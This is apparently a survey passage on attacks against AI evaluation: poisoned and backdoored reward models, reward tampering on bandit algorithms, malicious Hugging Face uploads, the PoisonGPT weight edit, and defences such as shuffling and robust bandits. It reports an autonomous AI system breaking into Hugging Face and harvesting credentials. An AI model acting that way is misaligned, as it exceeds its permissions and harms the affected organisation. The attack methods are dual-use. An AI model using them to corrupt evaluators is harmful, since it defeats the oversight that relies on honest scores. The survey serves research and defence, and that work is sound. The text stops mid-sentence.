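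A model can also learn a poisoned preference without fully acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two language models trained on data with 10% poisoned pairs learned to favor the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs. But on new prompts, they produced the kind of answer the attacker wanted only 30% and 7% of the time. The gap may be smaller for evaluators, because these models had to write answers and a reward model only has to score them.

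A planted trigger can leave traces inside a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined a text reward model trained on data that was 10% poisoned, so that a trigger in the prompt reverses the model's preference between two answers. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into features. A classifier using these features was 93% accurate at recognizing when the trigger had reversed the preference, compared with 54% using the raw activity. But the classifier was trained on examples of such reversals, which an evaluator who doesn't suspect a trigger would not have.

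### What an inflated score would do in a bandit run

None of these studies ran a bandit algorithm, but their scores are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose a poisoned judge gives the attacker's candidate 4.9, as in the strongest rare-word attack, and four honest candidates average 3.9. That one-point lead would give the attacker's candidate about 79% of the pulls after the first round, by the earlier calculation for UCB with five arms and 100 pulls. A clean judge would have given the same candidate about 1.5, the lowest score of the five.

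The weaker attacks would raise the candidate's score without changing the winner, because the candidate would still trail rivals at 3.9. It would score 2.33 if the attacker controlled only the text, and 2.96 if the attacker controlled both text and scores and used a rare word.

A bandit could use a pairwise judge by comparing each output with an answer from a fixed reference model. Suppose the attacker's candidate wins 95% of its comparisons and a rival wins half. If explore-then-commit (ETC) pulls each arm five times, the candidate wins more comparisons than the rival about 93% of the time.

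More evaluation data makes an attack fitted to a log harder, but it makes a lasting preference more effective, because chance is less likely to hide the candidate's higher average score. Shuffling the log or generating new outputs would not remove a trigger that the candidate puts in every answer.

BadReward would have a narrower effect. All candidates receive the same prompt, so a candidate gains an advantage only on prompts that contain the trigger phrase, and only if it produces the chosen content more often than the others. Wu and colleagues' attack is narrower still when it promotes a single output. If that output's score rises by four points and its arm has had 20 pulls, the running mean rises by only 0.2. To change the winner, the attacker would usually have to promote a feature that many of the candidate's outputs share.

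These experiments also partly fill the gap left by Hosseini and colleagues, whose logs contain no text. They show that attackers can corrupt text evaluators with seven or eight billion weights through training, but not whether a small perturbation calculated from a log would work on such a model. For a judge that writes whole-number scores, the perturbation would also have to be large enough to change some scores, or the bandit's running means would stay the same.

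## Studies that alter the logged data instead of the reward model

Several attacks on bandit algorithms change the rewards or records that the algorithm learns from and leave the scoring unchanged. With enough features, changing a linear reward model's weights is as powerful as writing new scores into the log, so both attacks can produce the same run. They differ in the access they require, how much the attacker has to change, and whether the effect persists when new data arrives.

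### Changing rewards during the run

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each pull as it happens and can lower the reward before the bandit algorithm receives it. The attacker has no log and aims to make the algorithm pull an inferior target arm almost every time.

The attacker lowers the reward only when the algorithm pulls an arm other than the target, and only enough to keep that arm's running mean below the target's. Once the other arms look worse, the algorithm rarely returns to them, so the total change to the rewards grows only in proportion to log T. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a much larger total change, because the attacker would have to alter the reward on nearly every pull.

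In a simulation with two arms whose average rewards differed by 0.1, the attack made epsilon-greedy pull the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. Liu and Shroff later designed a version that works on any bandit algorithm with logarithmic regret, even if the attacker doesn't know which one it is. Both attacks need access for the whole run.

### Editing stored rewards

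An attacker who alters a log needs access to it only once. In Liu and Shroff's offline attack, the attacker looks for the shortest vector of changes to the stored rewards that makes the algorithm choose the target arm next. For epsilon-greedy, the target arm's mean reward after the edits must exceed every other arm's by a small margin, though the attacker cannot prevent the algorithm from choosing an arm at random. For UCB, the same condition applies to each arm's mean plus its exploration bonus. Both problems are quadratic programs, like the one for changing a reward model's weights.

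Thompson sampling, another common bandit algorithm, is harder to attack this way. For each arm, it draws a random value from a distribution that is centred on the running mean and narrows as the arm gets more pulls. It pulls the arm with the highest draw. The probability that the target has the highest draw is an integral with no simple form, so Liu and Shroff use a stricter condition instead. For each other arm, they calculate the probability that its draw exceeds the target's, and they require these probabilities to total no more than the failure rate the attacker accepts. This condition is convex, so a standard solver can handle it, but the resulting attack may be larger than necessary.

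A small example shows which rewards the attacker changes. Suppose arm 1 has eight recorded rewards with a mean of 0.7, and arm 2 has two, 0.3 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.4. The attacker wants a greedy algorithm to choose arm 2. The shortest change raises both of arm 2's rewards by 0.24 and lowers each of arm 1's by 0.06, so both means become 0.64, and a tiny margin then puts arm 2 ahead. The length of this change is

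√(2 × 0.24² + 8 × 0.06²) ≈ 0.38

Raising only arm 2's two rewards, by 0.3 each, is a change of length 0.42. This is slightly longer than the change that alters all ten records, but it alters only two. Lowering only arm 1's rewards is a change of length 0.85.

In general, if the means differ by g and the arms have m₁ and m₂ recorded rewards, the shortest change has length

g · √(m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂))

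When one arm has far fewer rewards than the other, the length of the vector of reward changes is close to g times the square root of the smaller count. A bandit algorithm gives inferior arms few pulls, so the attack needs only a small change to the rewards. With 990 rewards for arm 1 and 10 for arm 2, the length is 0.94, about 4% of the length of the vector of original rewards.

Liu and Shroff measured this ratio in 1,000 simulated trials with five arms and 1,000 pulls. The target had an average reward of 0, and the other arms had random averages between 0 and 1. Every attack succeeded. The ratio stayed below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. The figure for Thompson sampling is probably somewhat too low, because the formula for the probabilities contains σ³ where the usual version of the algorithm would give σ, the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.1,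 the target needs only a hundredth of the lead that the usual version would require.

UCB's low figure also overstates the danger, because the target's growing bonus keeps its UCB score from falling far behind. In the two-arm example, the scores before pull 11 are 1.46 for arm 1 and 1.92 for arm 2, so UCB would pull arm 2 next without any attack. Forcing one more pull may be enough for an attacker on a news site that keeps the same choice until its next update. But in a comparison of generative models, the target could get that pull and still have a much lower mean than the winner.

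### Fake clicks in a real news log

Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, attacked algorithms that can choose different arms for different visitors. A contextual bandit receives a vector of features, called the context, such as a reader's age and past reading. For each arm, it fits a linear model that predicts the reward from the context, then adds a bonus for uncertainty. The attacker picks one context and one arm, and edits past rewards so that the algorithm chooses that arm for that context. The fitted predictions are linear in the recorded rewards, so finding the edits is again a quadratic program.

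Ma and colleagues tested their attack on a log of 8,000 visits and 20 articles from Yahoo's front page in May 2009. They targeted three types of user, each time trying to promote the article that the algorithm ranked last for that type, and succeeded all three times.

| Type of user attacked | Visits in the test data | Logged rewards changed | Test users who got a different article |
|---|---|---|---|
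| Most common | 5,508 | 82 | 54% |
| Middling | 106 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Rarest | 1 | 19 | 50% |

Every change turned a non-click on the target article into a click. The 82 changes affect just 1% of the log, but the lengths that Ma and colleagues report imply that the log contained only about 250 genuine clicks, or 13 per article on average. Anyone who counted the clicks on each article would notice one with 82 extra.

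The effect on other users could also reveal the attack, since two of the three attacks changed the article for half of the test users. In simulations, however, the median share of contexts affected fell from 44% to 4% as the number of features grew. Similarly, a small change to a reward model's weights affects new outputs less when there are more features.

The simulated attacks by Ma and colleagues also required larger changes to the rewards than Liu and Shroff's, with a median ratio of 26%. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that the attacker must manipulate about 26% of the rewards, but the figure is a ratio of lengths, not a share of records. The changes were probably larger because the log they built sampled the five arms fairly evenly, so the target had many more recorded rewards to outweigh.

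An attack on a contextual bandit can also be impossible. If the chosen context is orthogonal to every logged context of both the target arm and a rival arm, changing the rewards affects neither prediction, and the bandit chooses the rival over the target if the rival has the larger bonus. Such cases are rarer in larger logs, which helps the attacker.

### Corrupting the estimated value of a policy

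A hospital might use off-policy evaluation to decide from old records whether a new treatment rule is worth trying. An attacker who alters those records could get a bad rule approved or a good one rejected. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, 2024) tested how far an attacker who knows the data and the method can change the estimate of a rule's value. In their experiments, the attacker altered states, such as a patient's measurements, and left the rewards unchanged.

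To choose which records to alter, Lobo and colleagues use influence functions. These approximate how much the final estimate would change if one record changed slightly, including the indirect effect through any model fitted to the data. If I₁ is the influence of record 1 and Δ₁ the change to it, the total effect is roughly

I₁ · Δ₁ + I₂ · Δ₂ + …

The attacker selects the records that most influence the estimate and changes each one as much as a preset limit allows, in the direction that shifts the estimate most. Random changes within the same limit had no significant effect.

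The study compared five estimators. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) fits a model of future rewards. Per-decision (PDIS), weighted (WIS) and consistent per-decision (CPDIS) importance sampling give more weight to logged sequences that the new policy would be likely to produce. Weighted doubly robust estimation (WDR) combines a fitted model with importance sampling. The table shows 95% intervals for the error, in percent, on two medical simulations and three simple control tasks.

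| Task | BRM | WDR | PDIS | WIS | CPDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 343–441 | 140–893 | 1.4–2.4 | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Cancer treatment | 0.9–1.0 | 3.4–3.7 | 9–11 | 0.7 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Gridworld | 95–98 | 26–27 | 97–98 | 0 | 0 |
| Cartpole | 0 | 0 | over 4 billion | 0.02–0.05 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 0.05–0.07 | 0.02–0.03 | 98–100 | 100 | 47–99 |

WIS and CPDIS were the most robust, with errors below 1% on four of the five tasks. Both divide by the total weight, which Lobo and colleagues think limits the importance of any single record. But both failed on the fifth task, Mountain Car, where BRM and WDR barely changed, so no estimator was robust on every task. A "doubly robust" estimator tolerates errors in one of its two fitted models, but this does not protect it against someone who corrupts the data used to fit both.

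Lobo and colleagues say that corrupting 3–5% of the states is enough to cause errors of more than 340% on HIV and 100% on Mountain Car. However, the caption of their results table gives the altered share as 1.0, which in the paper's usual notation means every record. For HIV, a separate test that altered 5% of records gave an error of 334% with BRM, which supports the claim. The tables include no similar test for Mountain Car.

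The altered records were hard to detect. In the attacks on WDR, one standard outlier detector found all of them in the cancer data but also flagged 26% of the genuine records. Another found at most 8% of the altered records on any of the three tasks tested.

These huge errors arise because the estimators have to fill gaps in the log using weights or a fitted model, which a small change to the data can distort. A log of generated outputs has no such gaps, so altering one score only slightly shifts one arm's running mean.

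Related attacks target the data used to train a policy. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a malicious contributor to a shared dataset. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the attacker's total perturbation instead of setting the same limit for each record, so the attacker can alter some records more than others.

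### Adding fake records

An outsider usually can't edit other people's ratings, but can often open fake accounts and post new ratings. These have to be valid, so on a five-star scale the lowest possible fake is one star. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds valid fake records during the run. The attacker waits until a rival arm has had a certain number of pulls, then adds enough low ratings to push its mean well below the target arm's. UCB then avoids the rival arm for a time that grows exponentially with that arm's number of records.

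The attack's success depended heavily on when the attacker added the fake ratings. In a test with ten films from the MovieLens rating dataset and a million rounds, UCB chose the least popular film 99.68% of the time, but only 0.02% of the time when the attacker added the same fake ratings at random times. By the time many of those randomly timed ratings arrived, the popular films probably had so many genuine ratings that the fake ones hardly changed their means.

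Zeng and colleagues (2026) allow fake records only before the bandit starts running, so genuine rewards gradually dilute the fakes. If the target's average reward is close to the lowest possible value, the attacker has to promote the target as well as make its rivals look bad, because the rivals' rewards cannot go below that value.

Suppose the attacker wants to keep the target's mean at a height ρ above the lowest reward for T rounds. If its genuine rewards are nearly all at the minimum, this takes about Tρ/R fake top rewards, where R is the range of possible rewards. Each of the K − 1 rivals needs enough fake low rewards to bring its mean close to the minimum and its bonus below ρ. The paper's version of UCB has a bonus of 3σ√(log T/N), so this takes about 9σ² log T/ρ² records per rival. The total is

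Tρ/R + 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ²

A larger ρ means more fake records for the target and fewer for the rivals. At the best value of ρ, the total number of fake records grows as T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3), and two thirds of them promote the target. Zeng and colleagues prove that no successful attack on UCB can use far fewer fake records in this case, assuming the genuine log is small. In their attack on epsilon-greedy, half of the fake records promote the target.

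The attack can still require many fake records, even though their number grows more slowly than T. With ten arms, σ = 0.5, rewards between 0 and 1, and a million rounds, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, or 12% of the rounds. For 100 million rounds, it gives about 2.9 million, or 3%. If the target's average reward is well above the minimum, the attacker hardly needs to promote it, and the number of fake records grows only in proportion to K log T.

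The MovieLens experiment tested whether an attack could make UCB choose *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 viewers rated positively, over the most-rated films. Each film started with five genuine ratings. In every run, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after the attack. In the alternative attack, the attacker waited for UCB to choose a rival film and then replaced that film's reward with the lowest possible one. This required more tampering and was less effective, since UCB still chose other films in nearly half of the one million rounds.

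### Reading, editing or extending the log

The attacker only reads the log in Hosseini and colleagues' attack, edits it in Liu and Shroff's, and adds to it in Zeng and colleagues'.

| Use of the log | Example | Main influence on the cost | Effect once new genuine data arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Hosseini and colleagues | Number of features | Almost none on new outputs if there are many features |
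| Edited | Liu and Shroff | Number of rewards recorded for the target | Fades as new rewards accumulate |
| Extended | Zeng and colleagues | Number of rounds still to come | Lasts for the planned number of rounds |

Liu and Shroff's attacker needs only the mean and number of rewards for each arm, not their order. Shuffling the log would therefore not protect against this kind of edit, though it can disrupt an attack on the weights.

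An evaluator of generative models can also rescore stored images, whereas a news site can't repeat a past click to check whether it was genuine. Rescoring the outputs with a clean reward model would reveal edits to the saved scores. If the reward model itself had been altered, rescoring with it wouldn't reveal the problem, because the new scores would be as wrong as the old ones.

### Overfitting a log by accident

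People can also get a misleading result from a log by accident. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, studied the use of one log to choose a policy's settings. They simulated a problem with ten actions, trained policies on 1,000 records, and used another 1,000 records to compare 1,000 settings.

The estimated performance of the best setting so far rose steadily during the search. True performance did not improve when the log came from a moderately good policy. When the log came from a nearly optimal policy, the search ended with a policy significantly worse than the original, although its estimated performance had improved by a large amount.

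The estimates were not biased for any single setting. The problem comes from choosing the maximum, because a setting can come first by being good or by being lucky on these particular records. Saito and Nomura show that, on average,

estimate for the chosen setting ≥ true value of the best setting ≥ true value of the chosen setting

The chosen setting has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best setting. The best setting's estimate is correct on average, and the chosen setting cannot be better than the best, so the chosen setting's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. If 1,000 settings were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations too high.

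A more efficient search can lead to a worse choice. Saito and Nomura compared random search with a method that concentrates on promising settings. That method found settings with higher estimates, but when the log came from a nearly optimal policy, it ended up choosing a worse setting than random search did, because it had tried more settings with badly inflated estimates.

An analyst who tries many reward models on one log runs a similar risk, but a deliberate attack is far more efficient. In the earlier two-arm example with 1,000 features, the calculated perturbation closes a one-point gap, while a random perturbation of the same length typically changes the gap by 0.03 points. The best of 1,000 random perturbations would change it by about 0.1 points. An analyst who kept the most favorable result could therefore reverse the order of two nearly equal models, but rarely of two models a full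 point apart.

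## What is known from published models and real evaluations

There seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone tampering with a reward model or judge to change which model wins a comparison. Attackers upload malicious files to Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, and impersonate well-known developers there. But in the documented attacks, the harm came from code that ran on the victim's computer, not from the model's weights.

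### Malicious uploads and a break-in

Many developers store model weights in Pickle, a Python format that can run commands while the file loads. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that used this to open a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control the computer. Hugging Face's scanner checks uploads for functions on a list of dangerous ones, but it had flagged neither model, probably because the attackers had compressed the files in an unusual format.

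The files exposed a second weakness in the scanner, which checked that a Pickle file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python runs each instruction as it reaches it, so if a file breaks off right after the malicious command, the command runs before the error appears. ReversingLabs noticed the two models because its software flags model files that can start programs or open network connections. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and updated its scanner.

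A larger case followed in May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, with added instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The fake page reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 likes came from accounts whose names fit one of two auto-generated patterns.

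*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, a report from March 2026, describes a fake language model that had no real weights, only a 10.2 KB malicious file. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, according to the report. When the file was discovered, each of Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not yet examined it.

An intruder inside Hugging Face could do more, because they might be able to replace a model at its official address. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines, and an intruder collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was an autonomous AI system running on an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of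 tampering with public models or datasets.

The company later reported that it had found no unauthorised code changes or software packages either. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder lacked the access to ship one.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) lists similar supply-chain incidents: a compromised component of the PyTorch machine learning library that stole login keys, flaws in Hugging Face's own software library, and attacks on automated build systems. It also proposes an attack that changes the code around a model's weights but not the weights themselves. Such an attack on a reward model could change its scores even though the weights file matched the original exactly.

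Anyone who can run code on an evaluator's computer could enter whatever scores they liked without calculating a perturbation. The attackers in these cases wanted control of the machine or things they could sell. Altered weights would be more useful to someone who cares about the result of a comparison and wants to get past scanners that look for code.

### Two demonstrations

Security researchers Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker can get a replacement model to Hugging Face users. Software usually fetches a Hugging Face model by its author's name and the model's name. When an author deletes their account, anyone can register the old account name and upload a different model under it.

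The change is easiest to miss if the author first moved the model to another account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs that use the old address keep working. If the author deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and those programs receive the attacker's files.

Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names among the models that Google and Microsoft offered on their cloud platforms. They registered one name from each platform, uploaded a replacement model containing a reverse shell, and gained access to the machines that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names anyone could claim. After they reported the problem to Google in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared.

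The replacements carried code, but an attacker could deliver altered weights the same way. This would work even if the attacker had to wait until the log exists. Software that requests a model by name alone fetches the latest version, so an evaluator who once had a clean copy may get an altered one on a later run. However, the attack only works if the reward model's author has abandoned the account, and Saraf and Balassiano do not say whether any of the names they found belonged to a reward model.

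The demonstration that did involve altered weights dates from 2023. Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, edited the language model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a weight matrix W inside the network to

W + u vᵀ

where u and v are vectors. If k is the input to that layer, the layer's output changes by u(v · k). ROME chooses v so that v · k is large when the text is about the chosen subject and small otherwise. The perturbations that Hosseini and colleagues calculate are similarly selective, but for the logged outputs instead of a subject.

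The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of how well models recognise toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit, but ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing, and a quiz on the history of space flight would have been a fairer test. Checking a reward model is harder, because a perturbation fitted to a log has no subject that a tester could guess.

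Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the edit. Hugging Face disabled the page after Huynh and Hardouin publicly said the model was malicious. They worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for certifying where models come from, so they had a commercial interest in the danger they described.

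### What the lack of known cases can show

The defences on public repositories are poorly suited to finding altered weights, because safer file formats and scanners only deal with code that runs when a model loads (*Model-as-a-Trojan*, 2026). The same paper argues that no scanner could recognise a hidden behaviour in the weights before its trigger appears. That is probably too strong, since Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner designed to do this. But Microsoft built it for language models with backdoors, not for image reward models with a perturbation fitted to a log.

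The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against tampering if tampering was likely to be discovered and reported. If the probability of that is q, the absence of reports should multiply the odds that tampering has happened by 1 − q. The odds fall to a tenth of their previous value if q is 90%, but hardly change if q is 5%.

For malicious code, q may be fairly high, because security companies look for it and it leaves traces such as network connections. A tampered reward model, by contrast, would return plausible scores and a plausible winner, so the evaluator would have little reason to check them against a clean copy. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

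There are better reasons to think such attacks are rare. Changing the winner of a comparison benefits only someone with a stake in it, who must also obtain its log, whereas almost any criminal can use stolen passwords. Hosseini and colleagues posted their method only in February 2026, although anyone familiar with the older attacks on bandits could have worked out something similar.

### How common the target is

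The attack also works only if an evaluator runs a bandit algorithm on a log with a downloaded reward model. Hosseini and colleagues call ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor "widely used" but give no download figures. The aesthetic predictor has been used on a large scale outside research at least once, to select Stable Diffusion's training images.

Download figures don't reliably show how much a model is used. Attackers can inflate them, as the fake Privacy Filter shows. The fake Qwen2 model was downloaded 108 times, but nobody could have used it as a language model because it had no weights. The figures can also understate use, since a laboratory might download a reward model once and use it to score millions of images.

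There is less evidence for the use of bandit algorithms. Hosseini and colleagues write that practitioners increasingly turn to offline evaluation, but they name no organisation that chooses models this way. The works they cite for bandit evaluation of generative models are research papers on methods.

Large public evaluations such as the WMT translation competition use adaptive sampling, but with human graders. Chatbot Arena, whose voters compare two models at a time, also shows some models more often than others. Its organizers had proposed a rule that favors pairs of models whose relative strength is still uncertain. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena did not seem to follow this rule. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google had a sampling rate of up to 34%, ten times the highest rate for developers such as the nonprofit Allen AI.

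LMArena's operators give a different reason for the imbalance in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say they show the best models more often to improve users' experience. This resembles a bandit algorithm that favors the leading arms. But the votes are new and come from people, so an attacker has no reward model to alter and no log to read in advance.

### What developers do to rank higher

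Evidence that developers try to influence rankings is much stronger than evidence that anyone tampers with evaluators. Singh and colleagues studied about two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Developers could test many variants and publish only the best result, but Singh and colleagues say only a few knew this. LMArena replies that the policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer.

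Publishing only the best of many results inflates a score, just as trying many settings on one log does. The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Chatbot Arena's scale works like Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating after n votes is about

347 / √n

points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest of 27 equally good variants would on average come out about 2.0 standard errors too high, or 13 points. With 50 variants, it would be 14 points. LMArena's own estimate for 50 tests and 3,000 votes is about 11.

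A 14-point lead means winning 52% of votes instead of 50%, so this kind of selection mostly reorders nearly equal models. LMArena adds that the bias fades as new votes arrive. It rejects a figure of over 100 points, which it attributes to a simulation by Singh and colleagues that makes an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. Variants that differ in quality would produce a larger gain, but the developer would then also be releasing a better model.

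The two sides also disagree about a test in which the same model was submitted twice and scored 1069 and 1054. LMArena points out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. That is a fair answer to the charge that the ratings are unreliable, but a developer can still exploit chance differences by publishing only its best result.

Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on data that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that the result is weak evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items graded by a language model. Those features make the result more relevant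 to offline evaluation, which also uses fixed test items and a model as the grader.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after one of its models seemed to appear too rarely. LMArena was defending its own product. It promised that when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

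The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, as telling the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's published results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

This shows that large companies value a high rank enough to spend effort on it and sometimes to mislead the public, but none of it involved altering anyone else's evaluator. A developer that can improve its rank by testing more variants or choosing which results to publish has less reason to tamper with a reward model, and tampering would be much harder to explain if someone found out.

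## Tests of defences

An evaluator can shuffle or replace the stored outputs, use a bandit algorithm built to tolerate false rewards, verify the reward model's file, or check the model's scores against ratings from a trusted source. Hosseini and colleagues tested shuffling and two robust bandit algorithms against their attack. Nobody seems to have tested file checks or trusted ratings against that attack, but we can infer from how these two defences work which attacks they could stop.

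### Shuffling the log

Because the attack depends on the order of the log, Hosseini and colleagues tested shuffling the first T/4, T/2 or 3T/4 outputs before a run of T pulls. Every version of the attack succeeded much less often after the smallest shuffle, and less often still after the largest. The paper gives the remaining success rates only in charts. The rate without any attack was about 25%, and no defence could be expected to go below that.

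Reordering outputs does not protect explore-then-commit (ETC) if the same outputs still come first. ETC compares the means of the first m outputs of each arm, and a mean doesn't depend on order. With m = 5, an evaluator who shuffled only the first five outputs of each arm would still get the result the attacker planned.

Shuffling helps when it brings in outputs other than those the attacker expected. If each arm has 100 stored outputs, a random draw of five contains on average 0.25 of the five that the attacker expected. In the earlier two-arm example with 1,000 features, the perturbation of length 0.05 would then close about 5% of the gap between the arms instead of all of it.

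Under UCB, an attack that blocks the best arm works mainly by lowering the score of that arm's first output. After a shuffle, a different output usually comes first, and the arm gets more pulls. The lowered output may still appear later, but as the tenth output it would reduce the running mean by only a tenth as much. A longer shuffle tends to push it further back, which may be why shuffling 3T/4 outputs worked better than shuffling T/4. But once an arm has used all its shuffled outputs, its running mean is the same as it would have been without the shuffle.

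### An attacker who expects the shuffle

Hosseini and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows that the evaluator will shuffle. The attacker's easiest response would be to find out the new order. If the evaluator's public code shuffles with a fixed random seed, the attacker can reproduce the shuffle and plan for it. The evaluator should therefore pick the seed after downloading the reward model.

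If the order is unpredictable, the attacker can simulate many shuffles and look for one perturbation that works for most of them. A simpler attack on ETC targets the average of all the stored outputs instead of a particular five. In the two-arm example with 100 outputs per arm, a perturbation of length 0.21 gives both arms the same average reward over the log, so arm 2 wins a random draw of five about half the time. A perturbation of length 0.43 puts arm 2 one point ahead on average, and it wins about 94% of draws, as often as arm 1 does with the original weights.

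Blocking the best arm under UCB for every possible order of its outputs is harder, because any of them could come first. In the earlier estimate, lowering one output by 3.6 points took a perturbation of length 0.11. Lowering all 100 by that much would take a perturbation of length about 1.1, which is longer than the original weight vector.

Shuffling therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. It adds almost no work for the evaluator, and Hosseini and colleagues describe it as a partial defence.

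### Generating new outputs

Evaluating on new outputs is a stronger version of the same defence, because the attacker cannot fit the perturbation to noise in data that doesn't exist yet. As with unlimited data in the two-arm example, the perturbation has to remove arm 1's real advantage, so its length must be at least 0.71. Adding features doesn't help the attacker, because the distance between the arms' average feature vectors stays the same.

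The table gives the length of a successful perturbation for ETC with five outputs per arm. A perturbation of length 0.71 only makes the two arms level. For arm 2 to win 94% of comparisons with five new outputs per arm, the length has to be 1.41.

| Outputs that ETC scores | 1,000 features | 10,000 features | Chance that arm 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five the attacker expects | 0.05 | 0.016 | Certain |
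| Five drawn at random from 100 | 0.43 | 0.14 | About 94% |
| Five newly generated | 1.41 | 1.41 | About 94% |

With a random draw from the log, the attack still gets easier as the number of features grows. With new outputs it does not.

The evaluator could keep the log, use it to find the two arms that look best, and then compare those two on new outputs. With the small perturbation of length 0.05, arm 1 still leads by 0.995 points on new data, so an evaluator with 11 new outputs from each arm would pick it about 99% of the time. If the true gap were half as large, the same confidence would require about 44 from each. This check only works if the best arm reaches the final two, which an attacker could try to prevent.

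An attacker might also predict the new outputs. If someone extended the image log of Hosseini and colleagues with random seeds 101 to 200, the attacker could generate the same images first, since the generators and prompts are public. Choosing seeds at random after the download avoids this.

The figure of 0.71 also depends on how different the candidates are. In the earlier example, the marker let a much smaller perturbation close the gap even on new outputs, and a very distinct image style could have the same effect. Using new outputs protects against a perturbation that exploits noise, but not against one that changes how the reward model scores a generator's style.

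### Bandit algorithms that tolerate corrupted rewards

Some bandit algorithms are designed to find the best arm even if someone falsifies part of the rewards. Hosseini and colleagues tested their attack on two of them.

The first defence, in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), builds on arm elimination, which pulls the arms in turn and drops an arm once its mean reward is clearly below another's. An attacker who falsifies a few early rewards can make arm elimination drop the best arm permanently.

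To prevent this, their Fast-Slow algorithm runs two copies of arm elimination. The total corruption, C, is the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds. The slow copy makes each pull with probability 1/C and the fast copy makes the rest, so on average the slow copy receives a total corruption of at most 1, however large C is. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

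Lykouris and colleagues proved that with probability 1 − p the regret is at most a constant times

K · C · (sum over inferior arms of (log(KT/p))² / gap)

The method also extends to cases where C is not known in advance. Any algorithm that keeps the usual logarithmic regret on clean data must have regret that grows in proportion to C.

The second algorithm is designed for cases where the number of false rewards is limited, rather than their total size. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, assume that at most a share ε of each arm's rewards is false at any time, although each false reward can be arbitrarily far off. Their version of UCB replaces the running mean with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest share α of an arm's rewards and averages the rest.

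Their guarantee requires

ε ≤ α ≤ gap / (4 · (gap + 4σ√(6 log T)))

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. With a gap of 1, σ = 1 and 1,000 pulls, α can be at most about 0.009, so the algorithm tolerates fewer than one false reward in 100. Niss and Tewari call this constraint strong, and found in simulations that the algorithm still did well with 5% or 10% false rewards at random times. When the false rewards all came at the start, every algorithm they tested did poorly.

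The attack of Hosseini and colleagues had a 100% success rate against both algorithms:

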